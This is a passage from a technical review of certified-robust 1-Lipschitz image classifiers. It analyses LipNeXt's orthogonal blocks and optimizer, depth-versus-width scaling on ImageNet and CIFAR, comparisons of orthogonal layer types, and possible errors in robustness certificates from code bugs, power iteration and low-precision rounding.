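The experiments that varied depth alone stop at 40 layers, and most of them used CIFAR's small images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson went up to 128 layers on ImageNet and, in other runs, up to 2 billion parameters. Their network, LipNeXt, takes its overall layout from the LiResNet of Hu and colleagues, with a stem, a stack of identical blocks and a classification head. But the published block has no skip connection, so the largest test of depth against width provides only indirect evidence about residual networks.

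### Inside the block

A LipNeXt block receives a grid of positions with the same number of channels at each. It then does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, the same for all channels, so that later steps can tell positions apart. This is the positional embedding p.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Values that leave the grid at one edge come back in at the opposite edge.
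4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, then by another orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias b.
5. It replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

As a formula, with S for the shift and σ for the activation,

z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(x + p)) + b).

Adding p or b moves all inputs by the same amount, and R, S and M preserve length. The activation has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The Jacobian of the whole stack is therefore orthogonal at almost every input, and the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact at any depth. If LipNeXt stops benefiting from more blocks, the cause can't be shrinking gradients or a loose Lipschitz bound on the stack.

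The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MinMax up to rotations of its inputs and outputs, which orthogonal matrices on either side of the activation can supply. Rotating a pair (x₁, x₂) by 45° gives (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of the two inputs.

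After the last block, LipNeXt reduces each channel to its L2 norm over all positions. By the triangle inequality, this norm cannot change by more than the channel does, so the step is 1-Lipschitz. LiResNet has a learned neck at this point, but LipNeXt does not. Its classification head receives exactly one number per channel, so widening the network also gives the head more features.

A single block cannot pass all its inputs on unchanged, because it always shifts a quarter of the channel directions. Two blocks together can, if the second reverses the first block's shift and the biases keep the activations on their positive side. A network with an even number of extra blocks can therefore copy a shallower one, so the original puzzle about depth applies here too.

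### Why shifts instead of convolutions

LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal through the optimizer, and Brau and colleagues know of no way to do this for the kernel of a convolution. Shifts avoid the problem because they have no weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also justify shifts with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

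The theorem needs a condition on the size of the image, and the last step of the printed proof does not follow. The proof correctly shows that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries add up to 1 or −1. This does not imply its conclusion that only one entry is nonzero, because the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also meets both conditions. That kernel preserves length on an image three pixels wide, so the theorem fails there.

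A different argument shows that a length-preserving kernel has only one nonzero entry, provided the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, where k is the width of the kernel. Such a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. Suppose it has several nonzero entries, and shift a copy so that its first nonzero entry, in reading order, lands on the last nonzero entry of the original. No other nonzero entries overlap, so the inner product is the product of these two entries, which is not zero, and this contradicts perpendicularity. A 3 × 3 kernel needs an image only five pixels wide and high, and LiResNet's grid is 16 × 16, so the gap in the proof does not affect LiResNet.

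The theorem does not cover convolutions that mix channels, such as BCOP and SOC, which preserve length with much richer kernels. LipNeXt contains a convolution of this kind. It multiplies by R, shifts, and multiplies by Rᵀ, which combines each position with its four neighbours using the same weights everywhere. This is a convolution with a cross-shaped kernel, which is determined by R and never stored.

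Certified networks have used shifts before. In *LipShiFT*, Menon et al. (2025) adapted a transformer-like network that uses shifts instead of attention, and found that margin training strongly regularizes it.

### Updating an orthogonal matrix

BCOP, SOC and Cayley layers compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters in every training step, and backpropagation has to go through that computation. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself. An ordinary gradient step would spoil it, so the optimizer takes a different one. For a matrix W with gradient G, it computes

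A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), then replaces W with W·exp(−ηA),

where η is the step size. Since Aᵀ = −A, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. In two dimensions, the step simply rotates W by an angle proportional to the gradient.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson combine this with Adam. The entries of A come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, so Adam divides both entries in a pair by the same number, which preserves the symmetry.

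Computing the exponential of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so the optimizer uses only the first few terms of its power series, I + A + A²/2 + …. This leaves a small error at each step. For instance, if the series stops after A²/2, a rotation by 0.1 radians also lengthens vectors by about 0.00125%. A thousand such steps in the same plane add up to 1.3%. In a network with two matrices in each of 32 blocks, the product of the bounds could then reach 2.2. To prevent this, the optimizer periodically replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which sets all its singular values back to 1. It also uses Lookahead, an existing method that keeps a second copy of the weights and periodically moves it part of the way toward the current ones.

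### What the parts contribute

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson removed or changed one part at a time in a network with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels. These are the certified accuracies at 36/255, without generated data:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| no shifts | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| all channels shift, instead of a quarter | 67.4% | 39.1% |
| no positional embedding | 72.1% | 43.2% |
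| zeros enter at the edges, instead of wrapping around | 72.6% | 43.7% |
| no periodic return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| no Lookahead | 72.4% | 43.5% |
| MinMax | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| β = 1 | 72.5% | 43.2% |

Only the shifts make a large difference. Without them, the blocks never exchange information between positions, but the network still certifies more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. That is more than the smaller BCOP network of 2019 certified with its convolutions. Shifting every channel also lowers certified accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson suspect that the network then loses information about where features came from.

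The other differences are about a point or less. MinMax and β = 0.5 have the same expressive power, yet their results differ by 0.2 and 0.3 points, so gaps of that size probably mean little.

With zeros at the edges, every shift pushes some values off the grid, so the block no longer preserves length. On a 16 × 16 grid with the signal spread evenly, a block would lose 1/64 of the squared length, and 32 blocks would keep only 78% of the length. Certified accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. Exact preservation of length seems to matter less at this depth than we would expect from the first explanation, unless the network learned to keep the signal away from the edges.

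Prach and Lampert give another reason to doubt that learned spatial kernels are essential. In their experiments on subsets of the training data, a 1-Lipschitz network with eight fully connected layers reached about the same certified accuracy as a convolutional one when both trained for long enough.

### Sixteen times the parameters, by width or by depth

Almost all of a block's parameters are in R and M, which have width² entries each. The stack therefore has about

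2 × depth × width²

parameters. A LiResNet block of the same width has 4.5 times as many, because its 3 × 3 convolution takes 9 × width². With 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, LipNeXt has 1.07 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's totals fit a count in units of 2²⁰, or 1.05 million, and the figures below follow it.

The scaling experiments used 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, a radius of 1 and no generated data. One series varied the width at a fixed depth of 32 blocks, and the other varied the depth at a fixed width of 2,048 channels. Both series run from 64 million to 1 billion parameters, so their results can be compared at equal model sizes. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

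| Parameters | Width, at 32 blocks | Certified | Depth, at 2,048 channels | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 22.9% (40.5%) | 8 | 22.4% (30.7%) |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 24.5% (43.5%) | 16 | 24.7% (43.5%) |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 26.2% (45.8%) | 32 | 26.2% (45.8%) |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 28.2% (48.5%) | 64 | 26.9% (47.0%) |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 30.0% (51.7%) | 128 | 26.8% (47.5%) |

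Up to 256 million parameters, increasing depth and increasing width help about equally. Depth adds 3.8 points and width adds 3.3, and both series include the same 256-million-parameter network. Quadrupling the parameters again adds another 3.8 points through width but only 0.6 through depth.

In the width series, each doubling of the parameters adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points, and the last doubling adds as much as the earlier ones. In the LiResNet experiments on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, each further increase in width or depth gave a smaller gain per added weight. The difference may be due to the new architecture or to the larger training set. The 400 ImageNet classes have about half a million training images, ten times as many as CIFAR.

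The clean accuracy of 30.7% at depth 8 looks wrong because it is only 8 points above the certified accuracy, while the difference is 18 to 22 points in every other network in these experiments. It may be a misprint for 40.7%, which would fit the pattern. The certified accuracy is in line with the other results.

### One billion parameters in five shapes

Another series traded depth against width with the parameter count fixed at 1 billion. This also kept the number of multiplications in the stack constant, because the network uses each weight once at every position.

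| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

Depth 32 gives the highest certified accuracy, but size matters much more here than shape. The best and worst shapes differ by 1.4 points across a sixteenfold range of depth, while making the network 16 times larger by widening it adds 7.1 points.

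The last row contradicts the previous table. A network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels appears in both series, but its certified accuracy is 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other, and its clean accuracy differs by 2.6 points. The conference's page for LipNeXt lists no correction.

The answer to the main question depends on whether 26.8% or 28.9% is correct. If it is 26.8%, depth stops helping at about 64 blocks, and the deepest of the five shapes is clearly the worst, more than 3 points below the best. If it is 28.9%, going from 64 to 128 blocks adds 2.0 points, as much as the best doubling in the width series, and depth has not saturated. Each figure fits the trend in its own table, so the trends don't show which is correct.

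Both may also be right, if two runs of the same network can differ by 2 points. Then the differences among the five shapes, all smaller than 2 points, would not show that any shape is better. The gain from width would still hold, because accuracy rises at every one of four steps, by 7 points in total. Training the disputed network a few more times would settle the matter.

Even without this problem, the series would not isolate the effect of depth on the functions a network can compute, because depth also determines how far information travels. Each block passes information one position up, down, left or right, so on a 16 × 16 grid that wraps around, it takes 16 blocks for every position to influence every other. With 8 blocks, a position receives information from 143 of the 256 positions. This limitation could explain part of the gain from 8 to 16 blocks, but probably not a large part, since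 the 8-block network with 8,192 channels has the same limitation and still comes within 1.4 points of the best shape.

Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels also quadruples the number of pooled features that the head receives, whereas adding blocks leaves this number unchanged. Projecting the pooled features of every network to the same dimension before the head could test whether this explains the advantage of width.

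The one clear result on depth, whichever figure is correct, is that a plain network of 128 blocks trained without collapsing. Earlier plain networks had failed to converge at 18 blocks or had lost much of their certified accuracy by 40 layers. A very deep 1-Lipschitz network can therefore be trained without skip connections. It is unclear what made this possible in LipNeXt. Updating the orthogonal matrices directly is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested this by training the same block with, say, Cayley layers at several depths.

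Other plain networks have also gained from size. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) presents a faster way to compute orthogonal convolutions and uses it to enlarge the 2019 BCOP network from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters. This is again a factor of 16, though at a much smaller scale, and the network's certified accuracy rose by 6 points.

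### All of ImageNet

On all 1,000 classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained only networks with 32 blocks. They trained a separate network for each radius they tested, and set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Width | Parameters | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 40.3% (55.9%) | 21.1% (40.2%) |
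| 5,792 | 2 billion | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, had reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% at radius 36/255 and 14.2% at radius 1. The improvement is larger at radius 1, both in percentage points and in proportion.

The figures of 41.2% and 22.4% come from different networks, and training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion added 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1. The gain at radius 1 and the 1.8-point gain from the last doubling on 400 classes are both relative increases of about 6%, so there is still no evidence at radius 1 that the benefit of added width is shrinking. It is unknown whether 64 blocks would have done better than 32 on the full dataset.

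### Robust overfitting on CIFAR

Scaling up the networks went less smoothly on CIFAR-10. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compared two widths using only real images, then added generated images from Hu, Leino and colleagues and tried one larger width. All these networks have 32 blocks.

| Width | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
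| 2,048 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

With real images only, the larger network gained 2.0 points at 36/255 and lost 2.6 at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that increasing LipNeXt's size further continued to raise clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the small dataset.

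The results with generated images support their diagnosis. The images helped most at the radii where the larger network had lost accuracy. At 256 million parameters, they added 6.0 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. With them, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii. It also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, by 4.0 points at 36/255 and by 0.7 and 0.8 at the larger radii.

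However, the drop at 108/255 could also arise because the two LipNeXt networks sit at different points on the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Béthune and colleagues got the same pattern of higher clean accuracy, more certificates at small radii and fewer at large ones by raising the temperature of the loss, without changing the network or the data. A larger network fits more of its training images comfortably, so the loss concentrates on the difficult ones, much as it does at a high temperature.

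Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this reading in *LiST*. They looked for the Lipschitz constant at which a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When they trained networks with different constants, the best value was about 32. When they rescaled the scores of a finished 1-Lipschitz network instead, the best factor was only 1.85. They attribute the difference mainly to the 1-Lipschitz network's lower accuracy. The right scale for the scores therefore depends on how good the network is, and a setting that suits a small LipNeXt may not suit a large one. The loss alone can also move a network along the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 by changing nothing else.

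Dataset size alone doesn't easily explain the results on other datasets either. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. Yet going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at every radius, by 2.8 points at 36/255 and 0.4 at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains at those radii were 3.0 and 2.8 points. Perhaps these datasets are harder to fit, so overfitting begins only in larger models.

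Overfitting and a change of operating point probably both contribute. A change of operating point does not explain why the generated images raised accuracy so much at every radius, but it would explain why the step to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255 by less than 1 point. Certified accuracy on the training images would show how much of the effect is due to overfitting. If the larger network certifies more training images at 108/255 but fewer test images, it has overfitted. If it certifies fewer of both, the training loss has moved it to another point on the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy.

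Differences in training could explain why Prach and Lampert's networks overfitted CIFAR-10 while Hu, Leino and colleagues found that LiResNet underfitted it. Those differences less easily explain the LipNeXt result, because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson followed the training recipe of Hu, Leino and colleagues. The architecture changed, and the size rose from 83 million parameters in the enlarged LiResNet to 256 million or more. The reports of underfitting and overfitting are then compatible, because under that recipe a network of moderate size has too little capacity to fit 50,000 augmented images, while one several times larger has enough to overfit them.

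If so, how much a larger network helps depends on the number of training images, and certified accuracy in a depth series on CIFAR could stop improving because there is too little data rather than because of the depth itself. LipNeXt does not test this, because all its networks trained with generated data have 32 blocks and all its depth comparisons use only real images.

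## Which gains survive a fair comparison and a check of the certificates

Most record results came from changing several things at once. BRONet, for example, differs from LiResNet in its convolutions, pooling and loss, and its best scores also depend on generated training images. Identifying which changes matter requires experiments that vary one at a time. Certified accuracies are at a radius of 36/255 unless stated otherwise.

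### Seven layers with equal training time

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven types of layer in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss, optimizer and MinMax activation. They trained the networks for a fixed time (2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU) instead of a fixed number of epochs. The networks came in four sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, each twice as wide as the one before. For every combination of layer, size and dataset, they used 16 trial runs to choose the learning rate and weight decay. The table shows certified accuracy after 24 hours of training.

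| Layer | CIFAR-10, XS | S | M | L | CIFAR-100, best size | Tiny-ImageNet, best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.3% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| CPL | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| LOT | 63.4% | 64.6% | 58.7% | out of memory | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SLL | 61.0% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| AOL | 59.1% | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
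| BCOP | 58.5% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Cayley | 59.5% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |

Quadrupling the width, from XS to M, added between 1.5 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 for every layer except LOT. Doubling it again changed the results by at most a point in either direction. Larger networks complete fewer epochs in 24 hours, so they might still do better with enough training, but when computation is fixed, extra width stops helping at some point. Prach and colleagues did not run a matching series for depth.

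Prach and colleagues conclude that layers with a built-in skip connection, namely CPL, SLL and SOC, generally do better. They include SOC because the power series it applies to its input starts with the input itself. AOL and LOT, which start training as the identity, rank next, followed by BCOP and Cayley, which have neither property. Prach and colleagues suspect that MinMax reduces the variance of the features when it alternates with layers far from the identity.

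The table supports this only in part. SOC and CPL lead on both CIFAR datasets, but SLL ties for last on CIFAR-100 and is second to last on Tiny-ImageNet, where LOT, which has no skip connection, comes first. The seven layers also differ in much more than the identity path. The experiment gives clearer evidence on shrinking gradients. AOL, CPL and SLL can all shrink gradients, but Prach and colleagues found no sign that this harmed their results.

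### The BRO layer

Lai and colleagues built BRONet around the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, which computes its weights as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. The layer reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves every vector perpendicular to that span unchanged. For example, if V has the single column (1, 1), W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a). A square invertible V would always give W = −I, so the layer could not learn anything. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues move to the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix for each frequency, and apply the formula to each matrix.

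W is its own inverse, so a single BRO layer cannot rotate a plane by 90°, although two in a row can. The number of columns makes little difference to certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a network with 6 convolutions and 512 channels had a certified accuracy between 39.7% and 40.2% as the number of columns went from an eighth to three quarters of the number of rows. Halving the width to 256 channels lowered certified accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

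Halving the depth of BRONet-M did not reduce its certified accuracy on CIFAR-100. With 12 convolutions and 8 dense layers, BRONet-M reached 40.0% or 40.1%, depending on the loss. A network with 6 convolutions and 4 dense layers, but the same width and proportion of columns, reached 40.2%. Both were trained only on real images, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra layers would help with more data.

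### Seven convolutions in one network

Lai and colleagues also replaced the convolutions in the enlarged LiResNet and kept its dense layers. They trained all versions with generated images and the logit annealing loss.

| Convolutions | Number of layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 million | 76.6% | 47.4% |
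| SLL | 12 | 83 million | 76.8% | 47.6% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 77.7% | 48.7% |
| Lipschitz regularization | 12 | 83 million | 78.1% | 48.9% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 78.2% | 48.9% |
| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 78.3% | 49.1% |

Results on CIFAR-10 span only 1.9 points, and the top three are within 0.2 points of each other, less than the usual variation between runs. BRO's advantage here is its lower parameter count, not its certified accuracy. SOC and Cayley networks are half a point apart here, compared with 26 points in the 40-layer LipConvnets of 2021.

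The networks differ in depth because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky convolutions need so much memory. This makes the comparison less fair to those layers but more useful for judging the effect of depth. A network with two LOT convolutions comes within 1.9 points of one with twelve BRO convolutions. In 10-layer LipConvnets on CIFAR-100, LOT and BRO were never more than 0.6 points apart, so the type of layer probably explains little of the gap. If so, ten more convolutions added at most about 2 points to a network that already had eight dense layers and plenty of generated data.

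### Why the two SLL swaps disagree

Hu and colleagues had also put SLL layers into LiResNet in 2023 and certified 59.5% of CIFAR-10 images, 6 to 7 points less than with LiResNet's own blocks. In the newer comparison, SLL is only 1.3 points behind those blocks.

The eight dense layers probably narrowed the gap, because Lai and colleagues left them unchanged in every version, so the convolutions had less influence on the result. Generated images may also have narrowed it by reducing overfitting. The activation may have contributed too, since Prach and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that SLL works better when it alternates with MinMax.

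The error in the public SLL code cannot explain the low score, because it made the computed Lipschitz bound too small, which inflates certified accuracy. SLL was also not the best choice in these experiments. It was 3.5 points behind SOC with equal training time, and 1.4 points behind ordinary dense layers when Hu, Leino and colleagues compared types of dense layer. The size of the loss varies and seems to depend on the rest of the network.

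The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of layer. On Tiny-ImageNet without generated data, Lai and colleagues report certified accuracy at 36/255 of 29.0% for BRONet and 26.2% for the enlarged LiResNet, which they retrained. But the smaller LiResNet of 2023, which had no added dense layers, had already reached 30.6% without generated data. It was trained for a radius of 72/255 and the newer networks for 108/255, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, BRONet beats the retrained LiResNet by 2.8 points without improving on the best earlier result. A very large network can still do badly, as the same table lists an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters at 23.2%.

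### Larger networks or more images on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the main rivals are LipNeXt, which has far more parameters, and BRONet with generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, retrained | 98 million | none | 35.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 40.3% |
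| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 41.2% |

Lai and colleagues added BRONet's changes to LiResNet one at a time. The loss added 1.3 points, replacing the learned downsampling layer with a pooling step that preserves length added 0.5, and the BRO layer added another 0.5. Training with 2 million generated images then added 3.1 points. LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters leads BRONet by 3.6 points on real images, so the generated images helped nearly as much as having 23 times the parameters.

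LipNeXt's lead over BRONet could come entirely from its size. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised its certified accuracy by 0.9 points. If each earlier doubling had added about as much, a LipNeXt of BRONet's size would reach about 37%, no more than BRONet. This is a rough extrapolation from a single step, but it suggests that LipNeXt's design helps mainly by making very large networks practical to train.

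LipNeXt and BRONet can't yet be compared fairly at larger radii because they were trained for different radii. LipNeXt looks much stronger there, since its best network for radius 1 certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, while BRONet with generated data certifies 21.6% at only 108/255 (0.42). But that LipNeXt network has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 52.3% for BRONet, which was trained for 72/255. A fair comparison would need a BRONet trained for radius 1. Training LipNeXt on generated ImageNet images would show whether the gains from size and data add up.

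### Small errors grow with depth

All these comparisons assume that the certificates are correct. If each layer's true Lipschitz constant exceeds its computed bound by 0.1%, the excess compounds to 3.3% over 32 layers and 13.6% over 128. At 128 layers, a certificate for 36/255 would then hold only up to 31.7/255.

Such an error could be mistaken for a benefit of depth. Between 36/255 and 72/255, the certified accuracy of the enlarged LiResNet on CIFAR-10 falls by about 0.37 points for each additional 1/255. At that rate, an excess of 0.1% per block would inflate certified accuracy by less than 0.1 points in a network with 6 blocks and by about half a point in one with 36. Going from 6 to 36 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by only 1.4 points. There is no evidence that its bounds were off by this much, but gains from depth are small enough that such an error would matter.

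The SLL code shows how an error can arise. The 0.000001 that it added to qᵢ in the denominator is harmless when qᵢ is near 1. But take a block with one neuron of weight 1 and let q shrink to 0.000001. The divisor T is then 0.5 instead of 1, and the block computes

x − 4·ReLU(x),

which has slope −3 for positive inputs. The block triples distances, while the certificate still assumes a constant of 1. Training rewards large margins, so it has an incentive to find weights like these.

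Hu, Leino and colleagues discovered that the public code did not produce a 1-Lipschitz layer, and worked out a fix after contacting its developers. Their paper still lists the earlier scores for the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10, while Lai and colleagues list revised ones:

| Radius | Earlier score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 72/255 | 58.4% | 55.7% |
| 108/255 | 51.3% | 47.1% |

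The revision probably reflects the fix. Clean accuracy is 73.3% in both versions. If the network were unchanged, a true Lipschitz constant between 1.14 and 1.20 would explain all three drops. To reach 1.20, the constants of the network's roughly 135 blocks would need to exceed 1 by only 0.14% on average. Retraining may also have contributed, since clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 changed from 46.5% to 47.8%.

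With the revised scores, SLL's lead over the CPL network of the same size at 36/255 shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4, a gap that could be due to chance. At 108/255, SLL falls behind the large AOL network, which has a certified accuracy of 49.0%.

Attacks had not exposed the problem. Hu, Leino and colleagues list the accuracy of the largest SLL network under attack as 70.3%, 65.4% and 60.2% at the three radii. All three figures are above even the earlier certified scores, as they would be if the certificate were sound. Accuracy under attack is usually several points higher than certified accuracy, so attacks can reveal a large error in a certificate but may not reveal one smaller than that gap.

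### Power iteration and the GloRo code

Stopping power iteration early is especially risky for nearly orthogonal layers, because their singular values are close together. Suppose the largest singular value is 1.01 and a thousand others are exactly 1. From a typical random start, 100 rounds of power iteration give an estimate of 1.0005, and getting close to 1.01 takes about 300. If twelve layers each had the error left after 100 rounds, the true bound would be 12% higher than the computed one. Keeping the vector from earlier training steps helps, but the vector may still not point in the right direction.

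GloRo and LiResNet rely on power iteration throughout, while BRONet needs it only for its first few layers. The estimated norm is part of the training loss, so gradient descent can lower the loss by finding weights whose norm power iteration underestimates.

Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues recommend, works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector. It starts with G = W, repeatedly replaces G with GᵀG, and after k rounds computes

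‖G‖_F^(1/2ᵏ),

where ‖G‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each round squares the singular values, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest of them. The result is therefore an upper bound at every stage, so stopping early is safe. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

A certificate can be wrong because of a bug in the program that computes it, even if the formula is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a certifier for GloRo networks in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about its programs. Brau and colleagues report that this work uncovered exploitable flaws in the reference GloRo code. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images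 at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than those certificates allow. The MNIST network of Fazlyab and colleagues reached 63.4% at the same radius. The demonstration proves that the code can accept a network it should reject, but running the earlier GloRo networks through a verified certifier would be needed to show whether their published results are wrong.

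### Rounding errors and LipNeXt

The certificates' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. The number format bfloat16, which is common in low-precision training, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose one layer adds 256 to its input and a later layer subtracts 256. In exact arithmetic, the two operations cancel. In bfloat16, an input of 0.9 becomes 256 and then 0, while an input of 1.1 becomes 258 and then 2. The distance between the two values grows from 0.2 to 2.

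Ordinary 32-bit numbers have 24 significant digits, so the same failure would need a bias of about 17 million. A certificate can also allow for rounding. If rounding changes each score by at most e, the margin on the original image may be 2e too high, and the margin on a perturbed image may be another 2e too low. The safe radius for a 1-Lipschitz network is therefore

(m − 4e)/√2.

With e = 0.0001, this reduces the radius by less than 0.1/255.

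Training in low precision does not by itself invalidate LipNeXt's certificates. A certificate depends on the final weights and the arithmetic used to compute the scores, not on how training found the weights. Brau and colleagues are still concerned because LipNeXt relies on the optimizer to keep the matrices orthogonal. An error in training can therefore make the network's actual Lipschitz constant differ from the one the certificate assumes.

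The shortened matrix exponential is a minor risk. The number of terms depends on the Frobenius norm of the update A. The series stops at A²/2 only when the norm is below 0.05, and larger updates get one or two more terms. When the norm is 1 or more, the optimizer computes the full exponential. Only the shortened series that stops at A²/2 can lengthen vectors, by at most 0.00002% per step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reset the matrices once per epoch, so these errors have little time to build up.

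Storing the final weights in bfloat16 would cause a larger error. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, they raise the spectral norm of a large orthogonal matrix by roughly 0.2%. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks multiplies by such a matrix 96 times, so the product of the bounds could reach 1.22.

Computing the scores in bfloat16 would also undermine the guarantee. If an ImageNet image's colour values all lie between 0.5 and 1, converting it to bfloat16 moves it by about 0.4, roughly three times the radius of 36/255. These rounding errors would seldom push an image toward the decision boundary, but a certificate has to cover the rare cases too.

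Both problems are easy to avoid after training. For each matrix W, a program can compute WᵀW − I in 64-bit arithmetic and bound its norm by some δ, for instance with Gram iteration. The norm of W is then at most √(1 + δ). Dividing the certified radii by the product of these bounds corrects for any excess over 1. The final run can use 32-bit numbers, with an allowance for rounding.

Such a correction is unlikely to erase LipNeXt's gains. Judging by how quickly BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls as the radius grows, even an excess of 22% would lower certified accuracy by only about 2 points, while LipNeXt's lead over BRONet on real images is 3.6 points.
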